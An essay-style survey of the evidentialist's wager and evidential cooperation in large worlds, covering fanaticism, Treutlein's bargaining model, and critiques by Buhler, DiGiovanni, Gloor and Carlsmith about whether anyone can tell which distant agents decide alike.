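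Someone who accepts widespread incomparability may have reason to reject the wager. Under EDT, her options differ in infinitely many places, with some people better off under one option and others better off under the other, so she may be unable to rank them. CDT would still advise her to take both boxes. It holds fixed everything she can't influence, so taking both boxes saves one more person and makes nobody worse off, which is better by the Pareto principle.

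### Tiny credences

In Moral Newcomb, the credence in EDT that a player needs to justify taking one box falls quickly as the number of correlated agents rises. The figures in the table are for agents who are each 1 percentage point more likely to take one box if the player does.

| Correlated agents | Credence in EDT needed to take one box |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 1,025 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 8,800 |
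| 1 billion | 1 in 88 million |

If there are infinitely many agents, Expected Catching Up implies that any credence in EDT above zero is enough for the larger stakes to decide. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) likewise suggests that there may be a wager "given any nonzero credence in EDT". This resembles Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands a woman's wallet and promises an astronomical amount of good in return. If she multiplies the promised good by her tiny credence that he is telling the truth, she may have to hand over the wallet.

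Philosophers call decision rules fanatical when tiny probabilities of enormous value can dominate them in this way. Published criticism of the wager itself is scarce, but Baker examines the same difficulty for people who hedge between moral theories. Suppose a moderate theory values one option at 10 and a second at 5, while a fanatical theory values them at 5 and 1,000,000. For someone with a credence of only 1 in 100,000 in the fanatical theory, the options have expected values of about 10 and 15, so she should choose the second even though she is almost certain it is worse.

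She could avoid this by letting additional value count for less and less, up to a fixed limit. With a limit of 100, the moderate theory's preferred option wins in Baker's example by 9.97 to 5. But a limit can hide differences that ought to matter. Suppose she has 49 percent credence in a theory with 100,000 at stake and 51 percent in a theory with 10,000 at stake. Both amounts are far beyond the limit, so they count equally and she follows the second theory.

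She may also be unsure whether to adopt a limit. More is at stake if there shouldn't be one, so hedging between the two rules pushes her back towards fanaticism. Baker observes in a footnote that the evidentialist's wager uses the same reasoning. Someone who hedges and accepts the wager therefore can't easily use a limit to contain it. Ignoring very small probabilities altogether also has absurd results. For example, a lottery that almost certainly pays a penny but carries a tiny chance of doom would count as a sure penny.

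Some philosophers accept fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a vastly better outcome can be better than a certain moderate good. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues for this view. On that view, the last row of the table is no objection to the wager.

An altruist can accept a modest version of it without going that far. A sizeable minority of decision theorists favour one-boxing, so a credence of 1 percent in EDT is hardly fanatical, and neither is the belief that a few thousand agents will reason somewhat as she does. The shared value function also rules out one source of fanaticism that Baker finds in ethics, where for any moral theory there is another with the same verdicts and far higher stakes. If the altruist's own values determine what a life is worth, a decision theory can't raise the stakes simply by assigning each life a higher value.

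The modest version becomes unreliable when her credence in EDT is very small. Some theories give the opposite advice, such as one that tells people to avoid acts that would be good news, and under such a theory the stakes in favour of taking both boxes would be just as large. EDT is clearly the more credible of the two if she gives it 1 percent, but if she gives it one chance in a trillion, she has no way to tell which deserves more credence, and so no way to tell whether the wager favours taking one box or both.

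## Should an altruist serve the values of similar agents in distant parts of the universe?

In Moral Newcomb, the altruist and the agents who decide as she does all value saving lives. But distant agents who reason like her may have different values. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal that she should then promote their values as well as her own, because doing so is evidence that they promote hers. Oesterheld introduced it in 2017 as "multiverse-wide superrationality".

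Correlation between their choices rarely changes what impartial altruists should do if they agree about what is good, but it can matter a great deal if they disagree. For example, someone who wants only to reduce suffering and someone who mainly values art may both be impartial, yet each would spend resources on things the other considers nearly worthless.

### The argument for ECL

Oesterheld uses "multiverse" for any universe large enough to contain many agents whom we can neither observe nor affect. Such a universe might be infinite in space or have many branches, as in one interpretation of quantum mechanics. Agents in distant parts of it can't make agreements or punish each other for breaking them, but one agent's choice can still be evidence about another's.

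Suppose an agent cares only about reducing involuntary suffering, and very little of it remains in her world. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 unit by her own values. Or she can create a society whose members live happily, make art and do science, which is worth nothing to her but 100 units to distant agents who care about such things. If she considers only the effects of her act, she chooses to reduce the suffering.

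Another agent elsewhere cares about art and interesting experiences, and her world already has nearly as much of both as she could want. It also has wars, loneliness and blood sports, and she could relieve much of this suffering while giving up little of what she values. If the two agents reason alike, the first agent's decision to help is evidence that the second helps too. Each then gives up 1 unit and can expect up to 100 in return.

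The argument requires several conditions:

- Many agents elsewhere make decisions about cooperation that are linked to hers.
- Some of these agents have different values, since agents who all want the same thing have nothing to exchange.
- They care about what happens in her part of the universe. She can't benefit a being that cares only about its own neighbours.
- She can form some idea of what they value and can promote it at a low cost to her own values.

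Oesterheld argues that an agent's skill in reasoning about such problems doesn't determine what it wants, so agents with different values can still make similar decisions. This doesn't settle whether anyone can tell which agents these are.

### Helping agents who can't help back

Ordinary cooperation usually depends on reciprocity, but under ECL an agent may have reason to help someone who could never do anything for her.

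Suppose Alice can help only Bob, Bob can help only Carol, and Carol can help only Alice. Bob can't repay Alice, but if all three reason alike, Alice's choice to help Bob is evidence that Carol helps Alice. If they helped only those who could return the favour, none of them would help anyone.

Alice also doesn't need to identify Carol or check what she does. This distinguishes ECL from acausal trade, in which agents predict or simulate each other to reach a deal. Nguyen and Aldred (2024), in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, note that an agent in such a trade usually wants to verify that the other is cooperating, whereas an agent in ECL doesn't.

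Still, Oesterheld holds that she benefits only from helping agents who cooperate in the same way. If she also spends resources on the values of agents who would never cooperate, that is evidence that her counterparts do the same, and she gains nothing when they do.

### Why cooperators should use the same weights

An agent who wants to promote many sets of values has to decide how much weight to give each one. Oesterheld starts from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It implies that if a compromise ranks one option above another only when someone prefers it, following the compromise amounts to maximising a weighted sum of everyone's utilities.

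It doesn't specify the weights, but Oesterheld argues that all cooperators should use the same ones. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, by Johannes Treutlein, proves a version of this claim and gives an example that shows why. Alice has 10 units of a resource in her universe and Bob has 5 in his. Each unit either of them spends on Alice's values is worth 1 to her. Bob's values have diminishing returns, so spending *x* units on them in one universe is worth √(2*x*) to him.

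| Plan | Alice spends on Bob's values | Bob spends on his own values | Total for Alice | Total for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each serves only their own values | 0 | 5 | 10 | 3.16 |
| They compromise with different weights | 1 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 3.74 |
| They compromise with the same weights | 1.85 | 1.85 | 11.3 | 3.85 |

Alice and Bob each do better under either compromise than under none. In the middle row, Alice counts a unit of Bob's utility as 1.41 of hers, while Bob counts it as 2.32. Together they spend 3.7 units on his values, but too many of them in his own universe, where returns have already fallen. In the last row, both count a unit of his utility as 1.92 of hers, and Bob gets more from the same 3.7 units without any loss to Alice.

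Similar agents can all end up worse off if each gives her own values extra weight. Suppose two agents each count the other's utility at half the value of their own, and each can take 10 units of utility or give the other 15. Each values the other's 15 units at 7.5, so she takes the 10. If they had weighted both utilities equally, each would have received 15.

Equal weights are hard to define, though, because utilities have no natural unit. Oesterheld points out that rescaling every agent's utility to run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best would neglect an agent whose favourite outcome is almost never attainable. Most decisions would change her rescaled utility very little, so she may have no reason to join the compromise. Oesterheld suggests choosing the weights so that everyone expects to gain equally from it, although it is unclear how to measure those gains.

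The weights also depend on what the agents know. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a machine will make either strawberry or vanilla cake. Anna values strawberry at 2 and vanilla at 1, and Ben does the reverse. Each can send one portion to themselves or 1.2 portions to the other. We assume the two flavours are equally likely.

- If both keep their cake, each can expect 1.5 units of utility.
- If both always send it to the other, each can expect 1.8.
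- If both send it to whoever prefers the flavour, each can expect 2.2, because half the time they receive 2.2 portions of their favourite.

Before they know the flavour, both should prefer the last plan. But if the machine turns out to make vanilla, Anna gets nothing under this plan and would do better to keep her cake. They get the full benefit only if they choose their weights updatelessly or commit to them in advance. Oesterheld doubts that this problem will often arise in ECL, because an agent would need reliable knowledge about the whole multiverse to learn that its values will lose overall.

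### Treutlein's model

Treutlein's model allows for agents who don't know one another's values or circumstances. Each agent has a type, which covers what it values and what it is able to do. The expected utility of a plan for an agent of type *t* is

EUₜ(α) = uₜₜ(αₜ) + (*n* − 1) × Σₛ p(*s* | *t*) × uₛₜ(αₛ).

- α is the plan, which assigns an act to every type, and αₛ is the act it assigns to type *s*.
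- uₛₜ(αₛ) is the utility that one agent of type *s* produces for type *t* by performing that act.
- *n* is the number of agents.
- p(*s* | *t*) is the credence of an agent of type *t* that any given other agent is of type *s*.
- Σₛ is the sum over all types, including *t* itself.

The term before the plus sign is what the agent does for her own values, and the rest is what she can expect from all the other agents. Let α now be a compromise, and β what each type would do if it served only its own values. An agent of type *t* doesn't lose by the compromise if

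uₜₜ(αₜ) − uₜₜ(βₜ) + (*n* − 1) × Σₛ p(*s* | *t*) × [uₛₜ(αₛ) − uₛₜ(βₛ)] ≥ 0.

Her own sacrifice counts once, while the other agents' behaviour counts *n* − 1 times. When *n* is very large, her local result therefore hardly matters. What remains is a comparison between agents with other values and agents who share hers:

Σₛ≠ₜ p(*s* | *t*) × [uₛₜ(αₛ) − uₛₜ(βₛ)] ≥ p(*t* | *t*) × [uₜₜ(βₜ) − uₜₜ(αₜ)].

The left side is what she expects to gain, per agent, because agents with other values compromise. The right side is what she expects to lose because agents who share her values compromise too. (Treutlein's introductory summary reverses the signs on the left side, but the full derivation has them right.)

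A prisoner's dilemma from the same paper illustrates both effects. There are two types of agent, and any other agent is equally likely to be either. An agent can cooperate, which produces 2 units for each type, or defect, which produces 3 units for her own type and nothing for the other. Assume all the agents make the same choice.

| Other agents | Everyone cooperates | Everyone defects |
|---|---|---|
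| 1 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 22 | 18 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000,002 | 1,500,003 |

The unit she gives up at home outweighs what she can expect from elsewhere if there is one other agent, but it makes no practical difference if there are a million.

Suppose that a fraction *q* of the others share her values. With many agents, each of the others is worth 2 units to her if everyone cooperates and an average of 3*q* if everyone defects, so cooperating is better only if *q* is below two thirds. If they all share her values, the left side of Treutlein's condition is zero. She has nobody to trade with, and any compromise would take resources away from what they all want.

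In the example with 1 unit and 100, the condition is much easier to meet. Suppose each linked agent holds one of two sets of values, a fraction *q* of them share hers, and the two groups face mirror-image choices. Cooperation then brings her 100(1 − *q*) units per linked agent and defection brings her *q*, so she should cooperate unless more than about 99 percent of them share her values.

The links can also differ in strength. If equal numbers of agents hold each set of values, she should cooperate in this example only if her link with agents who want something else is more than a hundredth as strong as her link with those who share her values. Halving the strength of every link would not change what she should do. The proposal is therefore vulnerable if agents correlate mostly with others who share their values, which DiGiovanni (2025) considers plausible in *Why Evidential Cooperation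 in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*.

The model assumes that utilities add up across universes. That suits someone who wants as much total happiness as possible, but not someone who cares about average happiness or who wants a theorem to be proved at least once somewhere. It also assumes that all agents start with the same beliefs about how common each type is, and that they all know this. Treutlein calls these assumptions unrealistic for humans.

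### Dependency equilibrium

If the agents' choices were independent, the only equilibrium in this model would be for each agent to serve her own values at home. Treutlein therefore uses Spohn's dependency equilibrium, in which each agent does as well as possible given what her choice indicates about the others' choices.

In the game with ten other agents, a technical problem arises if everyone is certain to cooperate. To check that cooperating is best, we need to know what the others would probably do given that one agent defects. But that defection has probability zero, so probabilities conditional on it are undefined.

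To avoid this, we suppose there is a 99 percent chance that all of them cooperate and a 1 percent chance that all of them defect. If an agent cooperates, the others do too and she gets 22, whereas if she defects, they also defect and she gets 18. We then reduce the chance of defection to 0.1 percent, 0.01 percent and so on. At every step, cooperating still yields 22 and defecting 18, while the probability that all cooperate approaches 1. Universal cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium.

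Treutlein also extends a theorem of Spohn's to this setting, showing that any plan at least as good for every type as serving only their own values is a dependency equilibrium. In the proof, each agent believes that if she departs from the plan, the others will fall back on serving their own values, so she can't expect to gain by departing.

The theorem shows that agents could hold consistent beliefs that make cooperation rational, but it gives them no reason to hold those beliefs. They could just as consistently believe that nobody cooperates, or that everyone follows a compromise that gives nearly all the gains to one type. The proof also uses a quite extreme belief, that if an agent spends even 1 percent less on other values than the plan requires, cooperation has collapsed everywhere. It seems more natural for her to infer that her counterparts also spend 1 percent less.

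### Agreeing without negotiating

Since many compromises are possible, the agents need to settle on one without talking. Treutlein suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950. To find it, we subtract what each party would get without a deal from what it gets with one, multiply these gains, and choose the deal with the largest product. The last row of Alice and Bob's table is the Nash solution. Alice gains 1.3 and Bob gains about 0.68, and no other division of their resources gives a larger product.

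The Nash bargaining solution doesn't depend on the units in which each party's utility is measured, unlike a plain sum of utilities. It also never leaves anyone worse off than they would be without a deal, which a sum of rescaled utilities can do. Treutlein thinks it could be a Schelling point, an answer that people who can't communicate choose because they expect others to choose it too. Part of the evidence is that Google Scholar searches find more than ten times as many papers about it as about its main rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. This is weak evidence about what alien civilisations would choose, and Treutlein admits that Nash's fame may explain some of the difference.

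In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden looks for a joint policy for agents who differ in how strongly they think their choices are linked to others'. The policy should leave no gains unused, as judged by each participant's own beliefs, and divide the gains fairly. It should also either be a natural point to coordinate on or still work if other agents calculate a somewhat different policy.

All such proposals need a default, the outcome if there is no deal. The obvious choice is that everyone serves only their own values, but a bargainer can sometimes do better by threatening something worse. In one of Treutlein's games, each player gets 3 without a deal, but one of them can threaten an act that would leave her with 2 and the other player with −3. If they use the threat as the default, the Nash solution gives her 4.75 and him 2.5, less than the 3 he would have had without bargaining.

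Nobody makes explicit threats in ECL, and Treutlein doubts that threats should count. But agents who work out a compromise by imagining a negotiation still have to decide whether to include threats in it, so whether threats should count remains open.

Some agents may also have a reason to form their own coalition, because they do better by compromising only with one another. In another game, three players get 3 each by default. Two of them can cooperate particularly well and get 5 each if they ignore the third. The Nash solution for the whole group gives those two only 4.33 each and gives 5.67 to the third, who contributes almost nothing.

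A fairer division would solve the problem in that game, but sometimes no deal is both stable and at least as good for everyone as the obvious default. Suppose two players get 5 each by default and a third gets 15, because the third happens to benefit from what the others do for themselves. If the first two cooperate, they get 8 each and the third drops to 5. The first two won't accept less than 8 each, the third won't accept less than 15, and no plan meets all of these demands.

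Treutlein proves that a stable deal always exists when utilities are additive, as long as players outside a coalition might respond with whichever efficient compromise is worst for its members. If the default were based on those responses, the third player would have to accept less than 15, even though nobody has threatened him.

### How quickly the gains shrink

The benefits of ECL depend on how many linked agents have different values and on how quickly the returns to resources diminish. Treutlein compares two cases, both with two equally common types of agents that have equal resources. Agents of each type think others are more likely to share their own values. In the first case, the good that resources do, as judged by a given set of values, grows with the square root of the amount of resources. In the second, it grows with the logarithm.

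The figures below follow from Treutlein's formulas. The logarithmic case assumes that each agent has a billion units of resources. The gains are relative to everyone serving only their own values.

| Chance that another agent has the other values | Square root: share spent on the other values | Square root: gain | Logarithm: share spent on the other values | Logarithm: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
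| 50% | 50% | 41% | 50% | 93% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% | 25% | 30% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 9.4% |

With square-root returns, the gains fall sharply as the other type becomes less likely, because each agent expects fewer partners and each partner spends less on that agent's values. Stuart Armstrong calls this the "double decrease". With logarithmic returns, even an unlikely partner is worth helping, because small contributions are much more valuable. One percent of a billion units does 78 percent as much good as the whole billion, compared with 10 percent under square-root returns.

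Many altruists don't think that returns diminish at all. They may think, for example, that a universe with twice as much happiness is twice as good. *Universes can specialize* (Stein-Perlman, 2026) describes gains from trade that don't require diminishing returns. Our universe may be poorly suited to producing what we value most and well suited to producing something that others want, such as diamonds. Universes with different physics may have the opposite advantage.

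Suppose our universe can turn its resources into 1 unit of what we value or 10 of what the inhabitants of another universe value, and theirs can do the reverse. Both sides get 10 units if each produces what the other values, but only 1 if each produces what it values itself. Stein-Perlman suggests that our descendants could simulate other universes to learn what their inhabitants value. The exchange wouldn't have to be between pairs, because the inhabitants of one universe could earn credit with those who value diamonds and use it to get what they want from others.

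One reader objected that division of labour on Earth depends on moving goods to the people who want them, and nothing can move between universes. The reply was that the argument depends on caring about what exists elsewhere. Someone who wants happy lives to exist can be glad of them in any universe, but a diamond in another universe is no use to a person who wants to wear it.

### What proponents recommend

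Nobody on Earth can calculate the compromise, so Oesterheld offers rules of thumb. If a resource is only mildly useful by an altruist's own values but very valuable by other widely held ones, the altruist should use it for the others. In any decision, the altruist should give priority to the widely held values for which the decision matters most. The altruist should also favour projects that serve many sets of values at once.

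Oesterheld recommends that opposing camps of similar strength both stop working against each other. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who noted that charities for and against gun control could agree to "cancel" some of their spending and give the money to a cause they both support. Likewise, if an altruist promotes her own moral values at the expense of other values, that is evidence that her counterparts elsewhere do the same with theirs, and the efforts may neutralise one another. Oesterheld would rather promote moral pluralism, careful reflection about ethics, and ordinary cooperation between people who can influence each other.

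Most of this advice is appealing even without ECL. Altruists already have reasons to avoid wasteful conflicts and to reflect on their values, so the argument mainly affects how much weight they should give these aims. Following the advice requires a bigger change from someone devoted to a single moral view who has a chance to advance it at others' expense.

Oesterheld's most distinctive recommendation is to ensure that future AI systems reason correctly about decision theory, which he thinks is perhaps the most important thing we can do. These systems may know far more than we do about what distant agents value, and they may control the resources of many galaxies.

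ECL also suggests giving more weight to the values of alien civilisations. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden thinks this matters most for how much we should care about influencing how AI systems could benefit or harm those civilisations. His best guess is that ECL makes work on this 1.5 to 10 times as valuable. The range depends on his intuition that we would care somewhat about alien values even without ECL.

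Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* lists some of the work this might involve. Developers could try to keep AI systems from becoming spiteful or unwilling to compromise, and to prevent bad early decisions, such as rushing to make commitments before others do. They could also make AI systems sympathetic to ECL, so that even a system with the wrong values might cooperate with distant civilisations.

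ECL might also give us reason to care about the values of misaligned AI systems elsewhere, whose aims differ from what their makers intended. Finnveden doesn't think this significantly reduces the value of aligning our own systems. It might be worth building ours to have other desirable traits if they turn out misaligned, but he finds this question especially difficult.

Few people work on these questions. Some of the research took place at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), but CLR's *Overview* states that ECL is not currently one of the center's priorities.

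## Can anyone tell which distant agents decide alike, and what they want?

ECL recommends helping agents that nobody has observed. To follow it, an altruist needs at least a rough idea of which distant agents make choices correlated with hers and what they value. Some critics who accept EDT and agree that the universe is very large still doubt that a person on Earth can find this out.

Jim Buhler (2025), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, makes this case at length. ("Cause prio" is short for cause prioritisation, the choice of which problems to work on.) Buhler agrees that everyone should take part in ECL in theory. He then imagines Alice, who plans to spend her career preventing suffering on an enormous scale, and asks whether ECL should change her plans. He thinks it should only if:

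- a fair number of the agents linked to her have different values;
- she can find out what those values are and how common each is among the linked agents;
- she knows how to serve the resulting compromise better than she would by pursuing her own aims.

Buhler mainly disputes that Alice can find out what the linked agents value. He says that until someone shows she can, she should assume ECL changes nothing. He wrote the essay in 2023, warned that it states his views more strongly than he held them, and now thinks DiGiovanni makes the same case better.

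### What it takes to decide alike

According to Buhler, two agents decide alike only if they have compatible decision theories, form beliefs in similar ways and have compatible evidence. He objects that Oesterheld often writes as if the right decision theory were enough. Alice and a distant agent may both accept EDT, but if the distant agent weighs the evidence differently and concludes that their choices aren't linked, it will defect while she cooperates.

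Buhler also thinks that small differences can break the link. Alice may react differently to the same fact depending on her mood or on who tells her, so she may not even decide as she would have the day before. Buhler says that on an ambitious day he himself would look for reasons to think that he and another player were linked, and then calculate whether to cooperate, but on a lazier day he would assume there was no link and defect.

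Two agents may not have to form their beliefs in similar ways for their choices to be linked. If a stranger reached Alice's beliefs by a different route and then applied the same decision theory, the stranger would make the same choice. Someone who thinks similar belief formation is required can answer that this match might be a coincidence. A program that always cooperates will match Alice when she cooperates, but her choice is no evidence of what the program does. Similar belief formation therefore seems to be the usual reason to expect a link, but not a strict requirement.

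For simplicity, Buhler also treats links as all or nothing, but a change of mood might reduce Δ without bringing it to zero. When there are very many agents, only the relative strength of the links counts, so fragility matters only if it weakens Alice's links with agents who have different values more than her links with agents who share her values.

### Why linked agents might share her values

Buhler has a separate argument that the links do favour agents who share her values:

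1. If two agents decide alike, the reason is probably that they have similar origins, such as similar genes, experiences or mental architecture. It is less likely that different origins led to the same way of deciding.
2. Similar origins also tend to produce similar values.
3. The agents linked to Alice are therefore not a fair sample of all the agents who practise ECL.

Buhler supports the first premise by imagining that Alice plays a prisoner's dilemma after lunch. She is surely more likely to be linked with herself before lunch than with a randomly chosen agent from elsewhere who practises ECL. Similarly, two animals that look and behave exactly alike usually have a common ancestor. He notes that Tobias Baumann had made a similar argument.

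DiGiovanni thinks the problem affects humans and early AI systems, and probably advanced superintelligences too. He sketches a model of decision-making on which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values. In *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, he says an evidentialist considering an act should ask what to expect if her brain goes through the process of deciding on it, given everything else she knows, including her own reasoning about the decision. As in the tickle defence, her choice then gives her no evidence about distant agents beyond what her reasoning already gave her. His conclusion about shared values follows if the remaining correlations are mostly with agents whose whole deliberation, including its aims, resembles hers.

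Much of this is compatible with Oesterheld's claim that skill in reasoning doesn't determine what an agent wants. People with very different values may accept EDT, but two people who reason almost entirely alike usually want similar things. The dispute is about how much of two agents' reasoning has to match before one agent's choice is evidence about the other's.

Buhler's second premise seems right as a tendency, though people with the same upbringing often support different causes. The first is more doubtful. Biologists explain the likeness between two animals by common descent, but an agent in a distant region of space shares no ancestor with Alice, so any near-copy of her there arose independently. Near-copies must also be very rare, because so many details have to match.

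The lunch example compares one agent with one other, but Alice also needs to know how many there are of each kind. Suppose her Δ is 0.9 with a near-copy and only 0.0001 with a stranger who practises ECL. The strangers then matter more in total if they outnumber near-copies by more than 9,000 to one. Nobody knows the true figures, so the premise could easily be false even though Alice is right about lunch.

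### What the others might want

If Buhler is right that most linked agents share Alice's values, those who don't might still have fairly typical values. In *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Nguyen and Aldred suggest that even if we can cooperate only with a narrow set of agents, their values may be roughly representative of a larger set, such as all civilisations that evolved.

Buhler doubts this. An agent with different values must have followed one of a few narrow paths to end up deciding as Alice does, and it would be surprising if every set of values were equally likely to lead there. Buhler thinks that to work out what agents on each path would value, Alice would need simulations accurate enough to track the effects of tiny differences, and that these would probably use up more resources than she could gain. If she relies on crude simulations instead, he expects her to promote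 the wrong values and get nothing in return.

In a passage of his 2017 paper that Buhler quotes, Oesterheld admits that it seems impractical to work out what ECL implies about mass surveillance, abortion or the death penalty. But he argues that we can get at least weak evidence about distant agents' values, mainly from evolutionary psychology and the study of cultural evolution.

Buhler accepts that we have some clues about the values of ECL practitioners in general, but he denies that these clues apply to the few who are linked to Alice. Evidence about evolution therefore can't answer his objection by itself. Oesterheld's advice to favour acts that serve many sets of values at once is a better reply because it requires less knowledge. An act that serves nearly all values will probably serve even an unrepresentative group, unless the paths Buhler describes happen to select the exceptions.

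Lukas Gloor (2018), in CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, considers a rule of cooperating mostly with the value systems we know best, which requires no guesses about aliens. ("MSR" is short for ECL's earlier name.) Our following this rule makes it more likely that distant civilisations cooperate mostly with the value systems they know best. Alice benefits only if some of those civilisations are familiar with values like hers.

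### How much depends on the share with other values

A short calculation shows why both sides care so much about who is linked to whom. Suppose a share *w* of the agents linked to Alice have values different from hers, weighting each agent by the strength of its link. Each linked agent can give up 1 unit of value by its own standards to produce *b* units by another agent's standards. Let *t* be the chance that an agent with different values serves Alice's values when it tries to help.

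If Alice helps, she can expect to gain *wtb* units per linked agent from those with other values. She loses 1 − *w*, because the agents who share her values also give up their units. Her own sacrifice is again negligible if there are very many linked agents, so she should help when

*wtb* > 1 − *w*.

| Share of linked agents with other values | Benefit needed per unit given up, if help always serves Alice's values | Benefit needed if it does so one time in ten |
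|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 |
| 10% | 9 | 90 |
| 1% | 99 | 990 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 9,990 |

If attempts to help did as much harm as good on average, *t* would in effect be zero, and no share would be large enough.

Buhler concedes in a footnote that the gains might still be large even if only a tiny share of linked agents have other values, because the total number of agents might be enormous or infinite. Judging by the formula, he concedes too much. Suppose there are 10¹⁵ linked agents and one in a million holds other values. Alice then has a billion potential partners, but nearly 10¹⁵ agents who share her values each give up a unit. She gains only if *tb* is more than about a million. That is possible when helping requires almost no sacrifice, but having more agents doesn't make it easier, because it multiplies the gains and losses equally.

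Uncertainty about the share of linked agents with other values helps the case for ECL more. Suppose *b* is 100 and help always serves the right values. Alice is 95 percent sure that no linked agents hold other values, and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that half of them do. The expected share is 2.5 percent, so she expects to gain 2.5 units per linked agent and lose 0.975. She should therefore help, although she will probably get nothing for it. Buhler may be right that someone in her position is far more likely to be a "sucker" than to gain from the exchange, but Alice also has to consider how much she would gain. Ignoring other values is not a neutral choice either, because with these numbers it is right only if the expected share is below about 1 percent.

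Alice has little basis for choosing 5 percent. If she chose 1 percent, the expected share would fall to 0.5 percent and she shouldn't help. Some philosophers think that a person who knows so little should have an imprecise credence, which is a range of probabilities instead of a single number. If Alice's range runs from 1 to 5 percent, she should help at the top of the range but not at the bottom, so she can't use the calculation to decide. Adam Elga objects that imprecise credences allow an agent to turn down two bets that together guarantee a profit. DiGiovanni replies that the agent only has to commit to avoiding such combinations of choices.

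Nguyen and Aldred answer a related worry, that our acausal effects may be too unpredictable to act on. They say that if the world is large and such effects exist, all our acts have them, whether or not we practise ECL. This is a good reason not to single out ECL for having unforeseen effects. However, in following ECL, Alice would make a sacrifice for the sake of one particular effect, so she still has to estimate its size.

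Proponents can do little more than guess at the overall benefit. In a conversation that Nguyen and Aldred report, Oesterheld estimated that acting on ECL is worth as much to him as multiplying his own resources, and those of the linked agents who share his values, by 1.5 to 5. If there were only two sets of values, then under the formulas in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, even a multiple of 1.5 would require about 41 percent of linked agents to hold the other values, assuming square-root returns. With logarithmic returns and a billion units of resources per agent, about 2.5 percent would be enough.

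Nguyen and Aldred also quote a guess by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, that knowing everything relevant about ECL would be worth 5 to 10 percent as much as knowing everything relevant about aligning AI systems. Christiano later thought that some of the figures behind this guess were too low.

### Whether people could carry it out

Even if Alice had good estimates, she might apply them badly. Gloor lists many ways in which participants differ, such as how common their values are, how much others know about them and how easily others can benefit them. They may also belong to civilisations at different stages of development. These differences may make their decisions too dissimilar for one participant's choice to be evidence about another's. Gloor thinks this depends on how abstractly they view the problem. They could all adopt the same general method for choosing policies, even if it leads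 them to act differently.

They may also disagree about what counts as cooperating. Nguyen and Aldred imagine a distant agent who can keep a dollar, keep it and send us another at no cost, or pay a dollar to send us ten. We might expect the agent to send the free dollar by default, while the agent sees sending nothing as the default. Nguyen and Aldred mention unpublished work arguing that such differences in options are severe enough to make ECL irrelevant.

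Their own answer is that agents can commit, in general terms, to serving the combined values of everyone they are linked to. They think many different agents would find this commitment natural and would be in fairly similar positions when deciding whether to make it. One agent's commitment would then be evidence that others make it too, no matter how much their later options differ.

A commenter on their post objects that making such a commitment isn't the same as carrying it out. Suppose he later finds an act that is poor by his own values but very good by others. By then he knows how he is deciding, so helping would be evidence about agents in that particular situation, but might not be evidence about who made the earlier commitment. He could try to change his values now, perhaps by spending time among people with different ones, but he would be wary of making an irreversible change because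 of such a complicated argument. This is a serious objection for an ordinary evidentialist. An updateless agent could keep the commitment, but DiGiovanni is also sceptical of updateless decision theory.

Gloor is especially concerned about what he calls "superrationalizing", in which the rule a person thinks she follows differs from the one that guides her. Suppose most participants favour the same projects as Alice. She may find it convenient to support whatever is popular without much thought, and expect others to do the same, since that would benefit her. Someone with rare values may instead take great care not to harm any minority, and expect the same care from everyone else. Both are mistaken, because their reasons come from their own positions and the other participants don't share those reasons.

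He therefore thinks it is reasonable to question whether humans can get the details right enough to gain anything. The safest rule he offers is to promote other participants' values when doing so brings a large benefit and requires little sacrifice, and to avoid harming those values for small gains. He thinks people are unlikely to go wrong with this rule, but it is vague and would produce much less than the full benefit.

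The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more pessimistic. In a 2021 passage that Buhler quotes, he suspects that any such efforts based on our current understanding will look "very misguided in hindsight", even if the decision theory behind them is correct. He borrows Nick Bostrom's image of a ladder on which an act looks good from one rung and bad from the next, with no end in sight, and he thinks we are still near the bottom.

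This is a strong reason to avoid acts based on ECL that require large sacrifices or can't be undone, but not a reason to avoid studying the idea or leaving it to people who will know more. Oesterheld mainly hopes that better-informed successors will get it right. Nguyen and Aldred would also leave most of the details to the future, but they think some steps may be urgent. If a distant superintelligence already knows everything we did, our choices may no longer be linked to its choices, so we might have to make some commitments before others learn about us, or we about them. But making an early commitment based on an argument we barely understand seems to be what Carlsmith warns against.

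### Findings that could change minds

CLR doesn't say why ECL is no longer one of its research priorities, so the change is not much evidence against the idea.

Buhler invites proponents to offer a new argument that ECL should change people's priorities, or to show what is wrong with his conditions for deciding alike. The strongest evidence against him would be that agents with very different origins and aims make the same decisions about cooperation. Researchers could start by giving people with different moral views the same choice about whether to help each other's causes, then testing whether one person's choice predicts the choices of people with other values nearly as well as it predicts those of people who share her values. A positive result would be weak evidence about aliens, because all the participants would belong to one species. A negative result would be more damaging to ECL,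 because if choices aren't linked between people with different values, they are unlikely to be linked between civilisations.

Proponents should become more doubtful if someone developed a convincing model, as DiGiovanni has tried to do, in which the links between agents' choices nearly vanish once their aims differ. They would also have to give up the idea of a general commitment if later acts of helping turned out to be no evidence about who had made it.

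The answer may depend partly on physics. If most of the agents linked to Alice live in branches of a quantum multiverse that split from ours recently, they are nearly identical to her and mostly want what she wants, which would support Buhler. If the linked agents are spread across an enormous space, near-copies are probably so rare that strangers matter more, even if her link with each stranger is very weak.
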